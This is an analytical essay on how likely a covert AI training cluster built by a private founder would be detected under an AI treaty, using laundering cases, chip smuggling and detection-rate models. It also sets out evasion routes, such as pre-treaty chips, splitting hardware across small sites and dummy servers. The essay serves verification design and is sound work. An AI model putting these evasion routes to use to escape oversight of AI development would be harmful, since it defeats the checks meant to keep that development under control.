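A launderer wants to make money he can't explain look legitimate, while the founder wants to turn legitimate money into a secret machine. His bank has a record of the $900 million arriving from the sale of his company, so he can skip placement, and he needs layering only if he wants to hide that he is the buyer. A check on where his money came from would find nothing wrong, because the crime is in what he plans to do with the goods. His scheme is closer to buying parts for a weapons programme than to laundering drug money. GAO's survey found that few of the investigators who worked on weapons proliferation had used bank reports for that work.

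Other buyers would have a harder time. A company's auditors would ask about several hundred million dollars of machines they couldn't inspect. KPMG asked 1MDB similar questions about its fund units, although that did not stop the theft. A criminal group would have to launder its money before buying any chips, and could be caught doing so, as Da Ying Sze was. A rich individual without outside shareholders is probably the hardest buyer for a bank to catch.

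The founder then has to buy real chips, and few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, adds that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. A launderer has far more choice, since hundreds of American banks could take his deposits.

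But the founder would buy finished servers from one of many server makers or resellers, not from TSMC. The chip's designer knows its own customer but may have to rely on that customer to identify the next buyer. The New York banks that cleared dollars for Danske's Estonian branch were in the same position.

Delivery is riskier for the founder of a covert AI cluster than for a launderer. Danske's non-resident customers moved €200 billion without shipping anything customs could inspect. A furniture importer who launders money needs only an invoice, and may even prefer that the furniture not exist. The founder needs his servers to arrive. They have serial numbers and a delivery address, so an inspector who knows the address can go there and count them.

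The machines also need a building and a great deal of power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, finds American data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and other local documents. Its catalogue covers sites holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

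Today the founder could truthfully tell a planning office that he is building a data centre, and the project would be legal. Under a treaty that required owners to register every cluster above a certain size, the same answer would incriminate him if he had not registered it. This would give inspectors a large advantage over laundering investigators. Bruun & Hjejle's team could not prove that any particular payment at Danske came from a crime, whereas an inspector who found an unregistered cluster would not need to know where the money came from, or even what the machines were computing, to prove a violation.

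The people who train a large AI model in a covert cluster know what they are doing, whereas some of those who helped the Russian Laundromat knew very little, such as the airport worker who guaranteed enormous debts and earned $100. If the law against the training is well known, the people doing it also know that it is illegal. The cluster's technicians may know less, but they have to keep coming back to fix hardware. While Meta was training Llama 3.1-405B, its chips and other hardware failed about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day.

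The bank, by contrast, would have little to examine once the machines were in place. Danske's foreign customers made 9.5 million payments in nine years, any of which could have raised suspicion. The founder makes a few very large payments and then pays wages and electricity bills. Drawing ten megawatts for two years uses about 175,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. That is small compared with the price of the hardware, and the bills would look like those of any other computing business. A bank is therefore most likely to notice him early, while employees could notice for as long as the cluster runs.

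### What the hardware costs

Rahman calculated the cheapest hardware that could complete various amounts of training under a very strict monitoring regime. The table compares his figures with the pace of Sze's group, which laundered $653 million in about 5.3 years.

| Amount of training computation | Hardware cost | Time Sze's group would have needed to launder that much |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in a strict treaty proposal | $1.6 million | 5 days |
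| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | $31 million | 3 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 3.6 years |
| GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model (estimated) | $2.3 billion | 19 years |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 31 years |

The comparison with laundering therefore works best for a model like Llama 3.1-405B. The sums at the bottom of the table are larger than any single cash broker is known to have handled, and few private buyers could pay them. The $1.6 million at the top would hardly stand out, since the average suspicious activity report in FinCEN's study of Chinese networks covered more than that.

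Rahman's prices cover only hardware, not buildings, power or staff. He multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to include servers, and then by 1.23 to include the equipment that connects them, so chips account for only about half of the $441 million, or $219 million. A bank that watched only payments to chip suppliers could therefore miss much of the project's spending. Rahman also estimates that evading the rules at the EU threshold, with an ordinary internet connection, would cost about three times as much as an open data centre.

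The costs will also fall. According to Rahman, each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much AI computing power, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. If both trends continued and costs fell in proportion, the $441 million project would cost about $107 million a year later. Even under the strict treaty that Rahman models, with hardware improving by 6 per cent a year and software by 50 per cent, it would cost about $277 million after one year and $175 million after two. A financial alarm triggered by payment size would therefore become less effective over time unless the authorities kept lowering its threshold.

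### Would anyone notice?

Rahman compares private purchases of computing hardware on this scale to structuring, which means splitting a cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities. Enforcement agencies can detect structuring, so he argues that the hardware purchases are "easily detectable".

The comparison is weak. Structuring leaves a pattern because the law sets a cash threshold and people keep their transactions just below it. The founder pays by bank transfer, and no American rule makes his bank report a legal purchase just because it is large. Rahman also suggests that an authority could audit organisations it suspects of undisclosed purchases. That would probably work, but only once someone suspects the right organisation. A search that is easy with a known name is very hard without one, as the calculation with 4.8 million bank reports showed.

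Judging by his ratings, Rahman relies more on people and chip records than on banks. He rates whistleblower programmes "high" against private evaders and "low" against states. A chip registry that can verify each chip's location gets "high" against private evaders and "medium" against states, and surprise inspections get "medium" against both. He calls financial intelligence very well suited to the task but does not rate it. The ratings are his judgement, not measured detection rates. His high rating for whistleblowers depends partly on his scenario, in which the machines are spread across many places and need a large workforce.

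Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They conclude that inspectors would find most unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and that detection gets much harder below that size. If the owner conceals them, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out". This is a cautious claim, because it would still be true if inspectors found 95 per cent of such sites, and they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. They also warn that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study.

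Rahman's $441 million project comes to a little under 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, so the two papers disagree about roughly the same amount of hardware. But Rahman's paper is about whether someone would notice the purchase, and the other is mainly about whether someone would find the site. Both could be right if payments revealed a cluster that satellites missed.

The age of the chips may matter more. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty kept every new chip under control, inspectors would need to search only for chips that existed when it began. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to an owner, and they expect that further work could trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for about a hundred projects the size of Rahman's. A bank watching for new purchases would miss a founder who had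 bought his chips two years before the treaty. The bank might still have records of his payments, but an investigator would have to know which customer to look up.

Few treaty designers have planned to use banks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found financial intelligence in two. Seven included a register of chip locations, six included satellite surveillance, and five included whistleblower protections. Some of the other six may have taken financial intelligence for granted as ordinary police work, rather than considered and rejected it. But nobody seems to have worked out in detail what a bank should look for.

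Wasil and colleagues (2024) make one of the two proposals that include it, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They accept that no single method is foolproof and compare a good system to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The arithmetic supports combining methods. In the earlier calculation, a screen of bank reports flagged about 48,000 innocent files to find 18 relevant ones. Suppose a second screen, based on electricity use, also catches 90 per cent of the relevant cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, both screens would flag about 480 innocent files and 16 relevant ones. Investigators would then read about 30 innocent files for each relevant one, down from about 2,667.

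At Danske, the checks shared a weakness because each relied on answers from the Estonian branch. Checks on a cluster could fail in the same way if the bank, the chip supplier and the power company all accepted the founder's description of his business. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a better mix of checks, linking electricity data, job advertisements, satellite images and water permits in one network to find hidden construction or training. The post describes the idea as "very raw", and nobody knows how many innocent data centres such a network would flag.

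The most confident view comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), recommends rather than predicts that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

The plan depends on finding nearly every chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of chips, partly through chip companies' customer records. The group behind the scenario assumes that China might then run a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The group thinks the other side would very likely discover a project of that size by 2040, even without the lie detectors and other new technology in the scenario, though it is less confident of this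 than it is when the technology is included.

In *Additional research for Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, the group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. A reader's comment under the post quotes the group's estimate that China, if it started a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

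This optimism does not carry over easily to the founder. In one respect he is easier to catch than China, because he has no police force, no power over his banks and no way to stop his employees from going to the authorities. But the covert project in the scenario is about 50 times as large as Rahman's. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be enough for about 300 projects like the founder's.

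The AI Futures Project accepts that gap because it expects small projects to progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that even someone with all of the undetected 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, missing one small cluster would matter little for a long time. But finding 98.5 per cent of the chips will not be enough if dangerous models can be trained on far fewer chips much sooner than that.

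### Chip smuggling as a test

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and by default it refuses licences for China, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Smugglers who get around the rule spend large sums on these chips and hide who will use them, which is much of what the founder would have to do.

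They have done it on a very large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them. Prosecutors and journalists have therefore learned of about 45 per cent of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the highest figure is right. Dyck and colleagues estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of corporate fraud, which is between these two shares.

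These percentages overstate the authorities' success, because they can learn about smuggled chips without stopping them. Even the 300,000 known smuggled chips would be enough for 30 projects the size of Rahman's.

Reporters noticed chip smuggling quickly. In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. By the middle of that year, journalists at The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. If large-scale smuggling began no earlier than October 2023, journalists took at most nine months to expose it, compared with years to expose Danske, the Laundromat and 1MDB in substance.

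The smugglers were easy to expose because they talked. They were selling to many customers and had reason to be known, whereas the founder of a covert cluster has nothing to sell. Even after the publicity, Allen said the networks were still active when he testified. The Laundromat in Moldova also kept running for two years after the first press reports.

Two criminal cases are large enough to compare with the founder's purchase. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington. The servers' value is close to the price of Rahman's project, although they may have gone to several buyers. CNAS also describes a single $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100 chips. It reports that Chinese sellers used foreign shell companies.

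In the other case, American authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro, a large maker of AI servers, on 19 March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, according to the news site Dear Hueman. The accusations include forged documents and dummy servers. If they are true, the hardware was worth more than five times as much as Rahman's project.

The case matters because the hope of catching a covert cluster at the point of purchase rests partly on there being so few suppliers. They would be a strong barrier if they were all honest, but a corrupt manager at one of them could let through more than a careless reseller could. The 1MDB conspirators had similar help from executives of a real Abu Dhabi fund. Dummy servers would also weaken the most promising check on deliveries, because an inspector who only counts boxes could mistake the dummies for real servers.

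Arrests show that investigators found something, but not necessarily what led them to it. An informant or a bank report can stay confidential, as may have happened in Sze's case. Epoch AI's sources are indictments and news stories, so its figures cannot be used to determine how much the banks contributed to detection.

Trade records show the size of a purchase more easily than its purpose. C4ADS (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg and the New York Times have called it the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may lead back to China. The imports alone don't prove any wrongdoing, and outsiders who could see them still couldn't be certain who the ultimate buyer was. Rahman is right that purchases on this scale are detectable, because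 they leave records, but it is hard to tell a forbidden purchase from a lawful one.

Small shipments are even harder to detect. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At $25,000 per chip, the price Rahman uses for an H100, the total would buy 536 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

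Smuggling chips to China is probably easier than running a covert cluster in a market economy. Once the chips arrive, American police can't search the building, and the owner may not need to hide. The Decoder reported that Bloomberg had found plans for 39 data centres in western China to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The project documents listed the chips but not how the developers would get them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that buyers divert the company's chips, but Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official quoted in the same report, treats smuggling as a fact.

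The founder would have no foreign government to shelter him, and under a strict treaty he would face a chip registry that smugglers have not had to deal with. But he has to succeed only once, whereas a smuggling network constantly needs new suppliers, shipments and customers, any of which can expose it. The smuggling record is therefore good evidence that sellers and banks can miss purchases of this size, but much weaker evidence that a private owner could keep the machines secret afterwards.

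### Paying people to report chips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in both chambers of the US Congress in 2025, would pay people who report illegal chip exports. Informants could report anonymously to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export rules. The Senate had passed the bill by the time Rahman's paper appeared in May 2026, but it still needed House approval and the president's signature to become law.

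The model for a chip whistleblower programme is the SEC's, which offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. If the founder were fined the cost of his hardware, an informant paid at the same rates would receive $44 million to $132 million. A technician earning $150,000 a year would need almost 300 years to earn the lower sum. The healthcare cases suggest that rewards can bring more employees forward.

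Such a programme would suit chips better than laundering in one respect, because the founder's machines stay where they are and keep some value for as long as they run. Launderers pass the money on, so little may be left to fine by the time anyone acts. A law could let the authorities sell the machines and pay the informant from the proceeds, although chips lose value quickly and a treaty might require their destruction instead.

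The bill would not apply to the founder, though. If he buys his servers in the United States and runs them in Ohio, he exports nothing, so an employee who reported him could not claim a reward for an export violation. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. It would need a law against such runs and a definition clear enough for a technician to recognise one.

It would also have to work across borders. Rahman points out that one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders at a foreign state's project. An employee of a private project abroad could send a tip to US authorities, as Bradley Birkenfeld did from the Swiss banking industry, but would depend on those authorities collecting a penalty and on the local police being willing to visit the site.

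## The odds of detection before a covert cluster finishes its work

A tip about the founder's covert cluster helps only if it arrives before the cluster finishes training the model. Danske, the Russian Laundromat, 1MDB and Sze's network give a rough idea of how likely that is. The estimate depends on how long the training takes and how often people discover hidden schemes.

### How long the training takes

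Rahman bases his limits of 4.5 months and 740 days on how much a developer gains by starting later. Suppose two developers must finish on the same day, and that chips, methods and budgets together improve at a rate *g* per year. A run of *T* years has to start *T* years before that day, with resources that are weaker by a factor of e^(−*gT*). Its result is therefore proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. A longer run loses more from its early start than it gains from the extra time. Rahman's formula splits *g* into three parts:

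longest worthwhile run = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + investment growth)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At the present pace, a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year, training methods become three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs rises to 3.5 times its previous level. The logarithms, 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, add up to 2.67. The limit is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. Under a strict treaty, Rahman assumes growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year respectively, which lowers the sum to 0.49 and raises the limit to 740 days.

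The 740-day figure depends heavily on how well the treaty works. Rahman chose the slower growth rates after corresponding with the people who drafted a strict proposal. They want to stop progress in AI hardware and methods completely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. If hardware and methods did not improve at all, the formula would give no limit, and the founder could train for as long as he stayed hidden.

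The founder doesn't have to finish by either limit. His fortune is fixed, so his budget won't grow while he waits, and without the investment term the limits become 8.5 months and about 787 days. He could also stop sooner, since Rahman finds that even six months would be enough to exceed the relevant legal thresholds by a wide margin.

The limits also leave out the time needed to order servers, prepare a building and install everything. If that takes a year, which is only an assumption, people have 1.4 years to notice the faster project and three years to notice the slower one.

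### A rate from four cases

The simplest model assumes that a hidden scheme faces the same chance of discovery in every year, however old it is:

detection rate = number of exposures / total years hidden

chance of detection within *T* years = 1 − e^(−rate × *T*)

For example, if three schemes stayed hidden for 10, 4 and 6 years, that is three exposures in 20 years, or 0.15 a year. At that rate, the chance of detection is about 5 per cent within 4.5 months and 26 per cent within 740 days. Multiplying 0.15 by two years would give 30 per cent, which is slightly too high because a scheme can be first exposed only once.

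The real cases give almost the same rate. Danske took 10.1 years to go from its first known transaction to public exposure, the Laundromat 3.5 and 1MDB 5.4. Sze's network took about 5.3 years, if the charges became public soon after the police seized his cash. That makes four exposures in a combined 24.3 years, or 0.16 a year.

| Time available for detection | Three rounded cases | Four real cases | 95% interval for the real cases |
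|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 5% | 6% | 2–13% |
| 4.5 months plus a year of preparation | 19% | 20% | 6–39% |
| 740 days | 26% | 28% | 9–52% |
| 740 days plus a year of preparation | 36% | 39% | 13–66% |

The intervals are wide because four events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. With *n* exposures in *S* years, the lower and upper limits for the rate are the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points of a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, each divided by 2*S*. The four cases give limits of 2.18 / 48.6 = 0.04 and 17.53 / 48.6 = 0.36 a year. The three rounded cases give 0.03 to 0.36 a year, or a 6 to 52 per cent chance of exposure in 740 days.

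These intervals account only for the uncertainty from having a small sample. They are valid only if the model is right and the four cases are typical, and both are doubtful.

### What counts as detection

Publication is a poor measure of whether anyone could have stopped a scheme in time. The money had stopped flowing before the press described the schemes at Danske and 1MDB, and probably before Sze's case became public. At the Laundromat, the flow stopped at about the same time as the scheme was made public. The four schemes ran for a total of 22.7 years, with no clear case of publication while the main flow was still running. If such publications happened more than 0.13 times a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be less than 5 per cent. The chance of one during a 740-day run is therefore probably below 23 per cent.

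Other dates give very different answers.

| What counts as detection | Total years before it happened | Rate per year | Chance in 4.5 months | Chance in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5.7 | 0.70 | 23% | 76% |
| First warning to an outside authority | About 12 | 0.33 | 12% | 49% |
| Stop date | 22.7 | 0.18 | 6% | 30% |
| Public exposure | 24.3 | 0.16 | 6% | 28% |

The first row is too optimistic about detection in the founder's case. 1MDB's directors were asking questions within three days, and TD's staff warned their own bank about Sze. But the founder owns his company, so an employee who took concerns to the person in charge would be taking them to the founder himself.

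The second row counts only warnings that reached a supervisor, prosecutor or police force. For 1MDB it uses the first published story, in February 2015, because no clear earlier warning to an authority is known. For Sze it uses early 2021, when federal agents were watching him, and leaves out TD's reports because most did not name him. Both choices are debatable, but 0.33 a year is a better guide to the founder's risk than 0.70.

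The estimates also depend on the start dates. The calculation dates the Danske scheme from the takeover in 2007. If it began in June 1998, the Russian central bank's warning came after nine years instead of four months. The rate of first warnings then falls from 0.70 to 0.28 a year, and the chance of one within 740 days falls from 76 to 43 per cent. The chance of public exposure falls less, from 28 to 22 per cent.

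### Schemes missing from the count

The four cases leave out schemes that nobody found and schemes that someone stopped while they were small. Estimates for other crimes suggest that there could be many undetected schemes. Dyck and colleagues estimate that at most a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected price-fixing cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

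Suppose there were two undiscovered schemes for each known one, eight in all, and that each stayed hidden for five years before it ended. Suppose also that banks or police caught another eight after six months, before they reached a billion dollars. All the numbers except those in the first row are invented.

| Schemes included | Exposures | Years hidden | Rate per year | Chance in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
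| Four known schemes | 4 | 24.3 | 0.16 | 28% |
| Known schemes and eight never found | 4 | 64.3 | 0.06 | 12% |
| Known schemes and eight caught early | 12 | 28.3 | 0.42 | 58% |
| All twenty | 12 | 68.3 | 0.18 | 30% |

The two corrections almost cancel in the last row, but only because of the numbers chosen. The middle rows show the uncertainty better, since nobody knows which group is larger.

Schemes that are still running also lower the rate at which schemes stop, because they add years to the total without adding a stop. The exchange between drug cartels and Chinese customers ran for at least 6.9 years without stopping. If this network replaces Sze's group, the four cases contain three stops in 24.3 years, and the chance that a scheme stops within 740 days falls from 30 to 22 per cent.

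### What price-fixing cartels add

Economists have much larger samples of companies that secretly agreed to fix prices. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching such a cartel in a given year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) found a chance of 12.9 to 13.3 per cent for cartels convicted by the European Commission since 1969. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applied the same model to 70 Spanish cases and found 10.7 per cent.

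Used as detection rates, these cartel estimates imply a 20 to 29 per cent chance of catching a scheme within 740 days. The rate from the four laundering cases falls within that range, which makes it seem less likely to be due to chance. But the cartel estimates, like the laundering rate, come only from cases that someone discovered.

In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017), Harrington and Wei explain that the durations of known cartels show how often cartels end, but not how often detection ends them, because cartels can also end when their members fall out. The usual figure of about 15 per cent a year is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate, and Harrington admits that he misread it in an earlier paper.

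In their model, a cartel collapses with probability *k* each year and the authorities discover it with probability *q*. The chance that it ends in a given year is *k* + *q* − *kq*. Two invented cases show why durations cannot separate the two causes:

| Chance of collapse per year | Chance of discovery per year | Chance of ending per year | Share discovered within two years | Share never discovered |
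|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| 13% | 2.3% | 15% | 4% | 85% |

An economist who saw only the discovered cartels would find the same average duration in both rows. Amicus briefs and academic papers have nevertheless used such data to claim that a specific share of cartels escapes detection.

Some of the four laundering schemes may also have stopped for reasons that had little to do with detection. 1MDB's conspirators may have stopped because they were running out of lenders, and one account attributes the Laundromat's end to a quarrel over money. A training run also ends when the model is ready, so the founder could finish even if no one had failed to act on a warning.

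Harrington and Wei also settle a dispute about the direction of the bias by showing that it can go either way. If some cartels are much easier to catch than others, the known cases will include too many short-lived ones. If some are much more likely to collapse, the known cases will include too many long-lived ones, because the unstable cartels disappear before anyone notices them. In most of their simulations the error in average duration was below 20 per cent, though it reached 34 per cent. They suggest the analysis could apply to other conspiracies, such as drug gangs and counterfeiting rings.

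Ecologists' methods for counting animals offer another way to estimate how many companies in cartels go undetected. To count the fish in a lake, a researcher can mark a hundred, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) applies this method to companies, using those that the authorities caught more than once. It concludes that less than a fifth of companies in cartels are discovered. García-Verdugo and colleagues point out that this too is an upper limit, because the method also starts from companies the authorities have caught.

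The Spanish data allow a rough test of whether the rate is constant. The cartels lasted 9.4 years on average. At a constant rate, half should have ended within 6.5 years, and the standard deviation should also have been 9.4 years. The actual median was 7.8 years and the standard deviation was 7.6, so the sample has fewer very short cartels than a constant rate predicts. A constant rate also predicts that the logarithm of the share of cartels still running falls in a straight line. García-Verdugo and colleagues say their data fit the model because the logarithm of the share that had ended rises in a nearly straight line, but the test they describe doesn't support a constant rate.

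The scarcity of short cartels could mean that authorities rarely notice new ones, or that very short ones leave too little evidence for a case. If new schemes are harder to notice, the model overestimates the chance of catching a 4.5-month training run.

Cartels may also be easier to catch than the founder. A cartel needs several companies, and many countries reduce or cancel the fine for a member that confesses. Its overcharged customers may also complain. The founder has no partner companies or customers, so most of the people who could report him work for him or sell to him.

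### More staff, more spending

A project's risk of exposure should rise with the number of people who know about it. If each of 50 employees has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the expected number of reports is 0.25 a year, and the chance of at least one within 740 days is 40 per cent. With 200 employees, that chance is 87 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for secret AI projects.

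In this model, finishing sooner doesn't lower the founder's risk if it takes proportionally more people. Fifty employees for two years and 100 employees for one year both amount to 100 years of employment, so the chance that someone talks is the same. If the risk depends mainly on how long the site exists, a shorter run is safer. Rahman recognises both effects and expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to choose runs close to the time limit.

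But employees do not decide independently whether to report. High pay or fear can keep a whole team quiet, and one resignation can make several people reconsider. Danske's Estonian branch had many employees, but Howard Wilkinson did not write to head office until almost seven years after the takeover. Adding staff to a loyal team may therefore raise the risk of detection less than the formula predicts.

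The financial risk changes in the other direction, because the founder makes nearly all his large payments at the start. Suppose banks expose him at a rate of 0.4 per year during the year of purchases and 0.05 per year afterwards. His risk over the three years is 39 per cent, the same as with the constant rate of 0.16. But once he has bought everything, his risk over the 740 days of training is only 10 per cent.

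### Time lost after the warning

An authority that needs *L* days to act on a warning must receive it at least *L* days before the training ends, so the time available for detection is *L* days shorter. This adjustment applies only to rates based on first warnings, because rates based on stop dates already include the response time.

| Response lag | Days left in a 740-day run | Chance of stopping it, at 0.70 warnings a year | Chance of stopping it, at 0.33 a year |
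|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 76% | 49% |
| One month | 710 | 74% | 48% |
| Six months | 558 | 66% | 40% |
| 488 days (minimum for Sze's network) | 252 | 38% | 21% |
| 726 days (Danske after Wilkinson's email) | 14 | 3% | 1% |

If the response to a report took as long as it did with the Laundromat or 1MDB, the training would be over before anyone acted, even if someone reported it on the first day. A six-month lag would also be too long for a 4.5-month run. If a year of purchases comes first, a warning during that year could still arrive early enough, so it would be much more valuable than the same warning during training.

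The authorities could probably act faster against a cluster than against a bank, because they would not have to prove that any money was dirty and could cut the power to a building. But they might have reasons to wait, as Singapore's police did for about a year and a half. Rahman's cheapest version of the $441 million project spreads the machines over 625 small sites, and some newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites. He therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole network, and preparing those visits would take time.

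Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection and leave the response to later work. Judging by the table, a faster response could matter more than a moderate improvement in detection. With 0.33 warnings a year and a 726-day lag, the chance of stopping the run is about 1 per cent. Doubling the warning rate would raise it to about 3 per cent, while responding within a month at the original rate would raise it to 48 per cent.

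### Several ways to find the same cluster

A regime would use other methods besides relying on banks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests searching financial records for chip purchases, chip rentals and hiring, and running sting operations against researchers or chip owners willing to join a secret project. A sting could expose the project's founder before he had any machines. Undercover agents caught BCCI in much the same way.

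*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, interviews and surveillance of the power grid. If such channels work independently, the chance that all of them miss the founder is the product of their separate chances of missing him:

combined chance = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃)

Suppose that over 740 days the financial trail has a 28 per cent chance of exposing a covert cluster, insiders 40 per cent and a physical search 30 per cent. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then about 70 per cent. The 28 per cent figure comes from the laundering cases, but the 40 and 30 per cent figures are invented.

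The channels are unlikely to be independent, because a founder who hides his payments well will probably also choose his staff and building carefully. Suppose half of all founders are careless and half are careful, with the same average chances as before:

| Type of founder | Financial trail | Insiders | Physical search | At least one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50% | 70% | 50% | 93% |
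| Careful | 6% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Average of the two | 28% | 40% | 30% | 58% |

The average chance of detection falls from 70 to 58 per cent, but the difference between careless and careful founders matters more. An agency could catch nearly every careless founder, conclude that its system works well, and still miss three out of four careful ones.

Some physical methods also fail together, because satellites, aircraft and electricity records all find large sites more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. A 100-kilowatt site uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. The problem gets worse as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,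 computing power per watt grows about 1.6 times a year, so a cluster that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 4 with chips bought two years from now.

Insiders complement these methods well. If the founder splits his cluster into hundreds of small sites, satellites are less likely to find it, but he needs more staff who could report him. A second satellite programme would add less than insiders do, because small buildings would be hard for it to spot too.

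The founder can also choose his route. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible evader will look for the lowest-risk violation. Suppose he has a 70 per cent chance of being caught if he buys new chips, but only 25 per cent if he uses chips he acquired before the treaty. His real risk is then 25 per cent, and better monitoring of new purchases would not change it. Having several detection channels on one route raises the odds of catching him there, but it doesn't make up for leaving another route unmonitored.

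Even a good chance of stopping one founder may be too low for a treaty that has to stop all of them. If three founders try independently and the authorities have a 70 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all three is only 34 per cent. If the chance of stopping each is 28 per cent, the chance of stopping all three is about 2 per cent.

### The case against using these numbers

Three or four laundering cases can give only a starting estimate, and one could reasonably argue that they shouldn't be used even for that. The sample contains only famous schemes, the founder doesn't need to launder anything, and a treaty might create inspectors and rewards that none of these cases had. A figure such as 28 per cent could make a weak comparison look like a measurement, and people may remember the figure but forget its 9 to 52 per cent interval.

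Adding the six other large schemes, from BCCI to the Prince Group, would not solve this. The total would be roughly ten exposures in 67 years, and the rate would hardly change, at 0.15 a year. The interval for the chance of detection within 740 days would narrow to between 14 and 40 per cent, but this would mostly create false confidence, because the added cases are just as famous as the first four and some of their start dates are guesses.

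The estimate depends more on which cases are used for comparison than on how many there are. Journalists exposed large-scale chip smuggling within about nine months. At that rate, 1.3 exposures a year, the chance of detection within 740 days would be 93 per cent. That is probably too high for the founder, who doesn't have to find customers as smugglers do. Still, starting with smuggling would lead to almost the opposite conclusion from starting with Danske.

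Leaving out figures altogether also makes claims hard to check. Rahman's claim that large private purchases are "easily detectable" implies an estimate of the odds, but gives no number to test. The laundering cases are strong enough evidence to challenge that claim, but not to choose between a 20 and a 40 per cent chance of detection, or to decide how much secret computing power a treaty can safely tolerate.

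Governments could replace the estimate with better evidence before any treaty existed. A test team could try to buy and install a small cluster under a false business description, with a few senior officials informed in advance. Repeated tests would show how often banks, suppliers and power companies raised an alarm, and how long the authorities took to respond. If ten independent attempts produced no alarm, the true chance of an alarm on any one attempt would probably be below 26 per cent. The teams would know about every attempt that went undetected, whereas nobody knows how many laundering schemes did.
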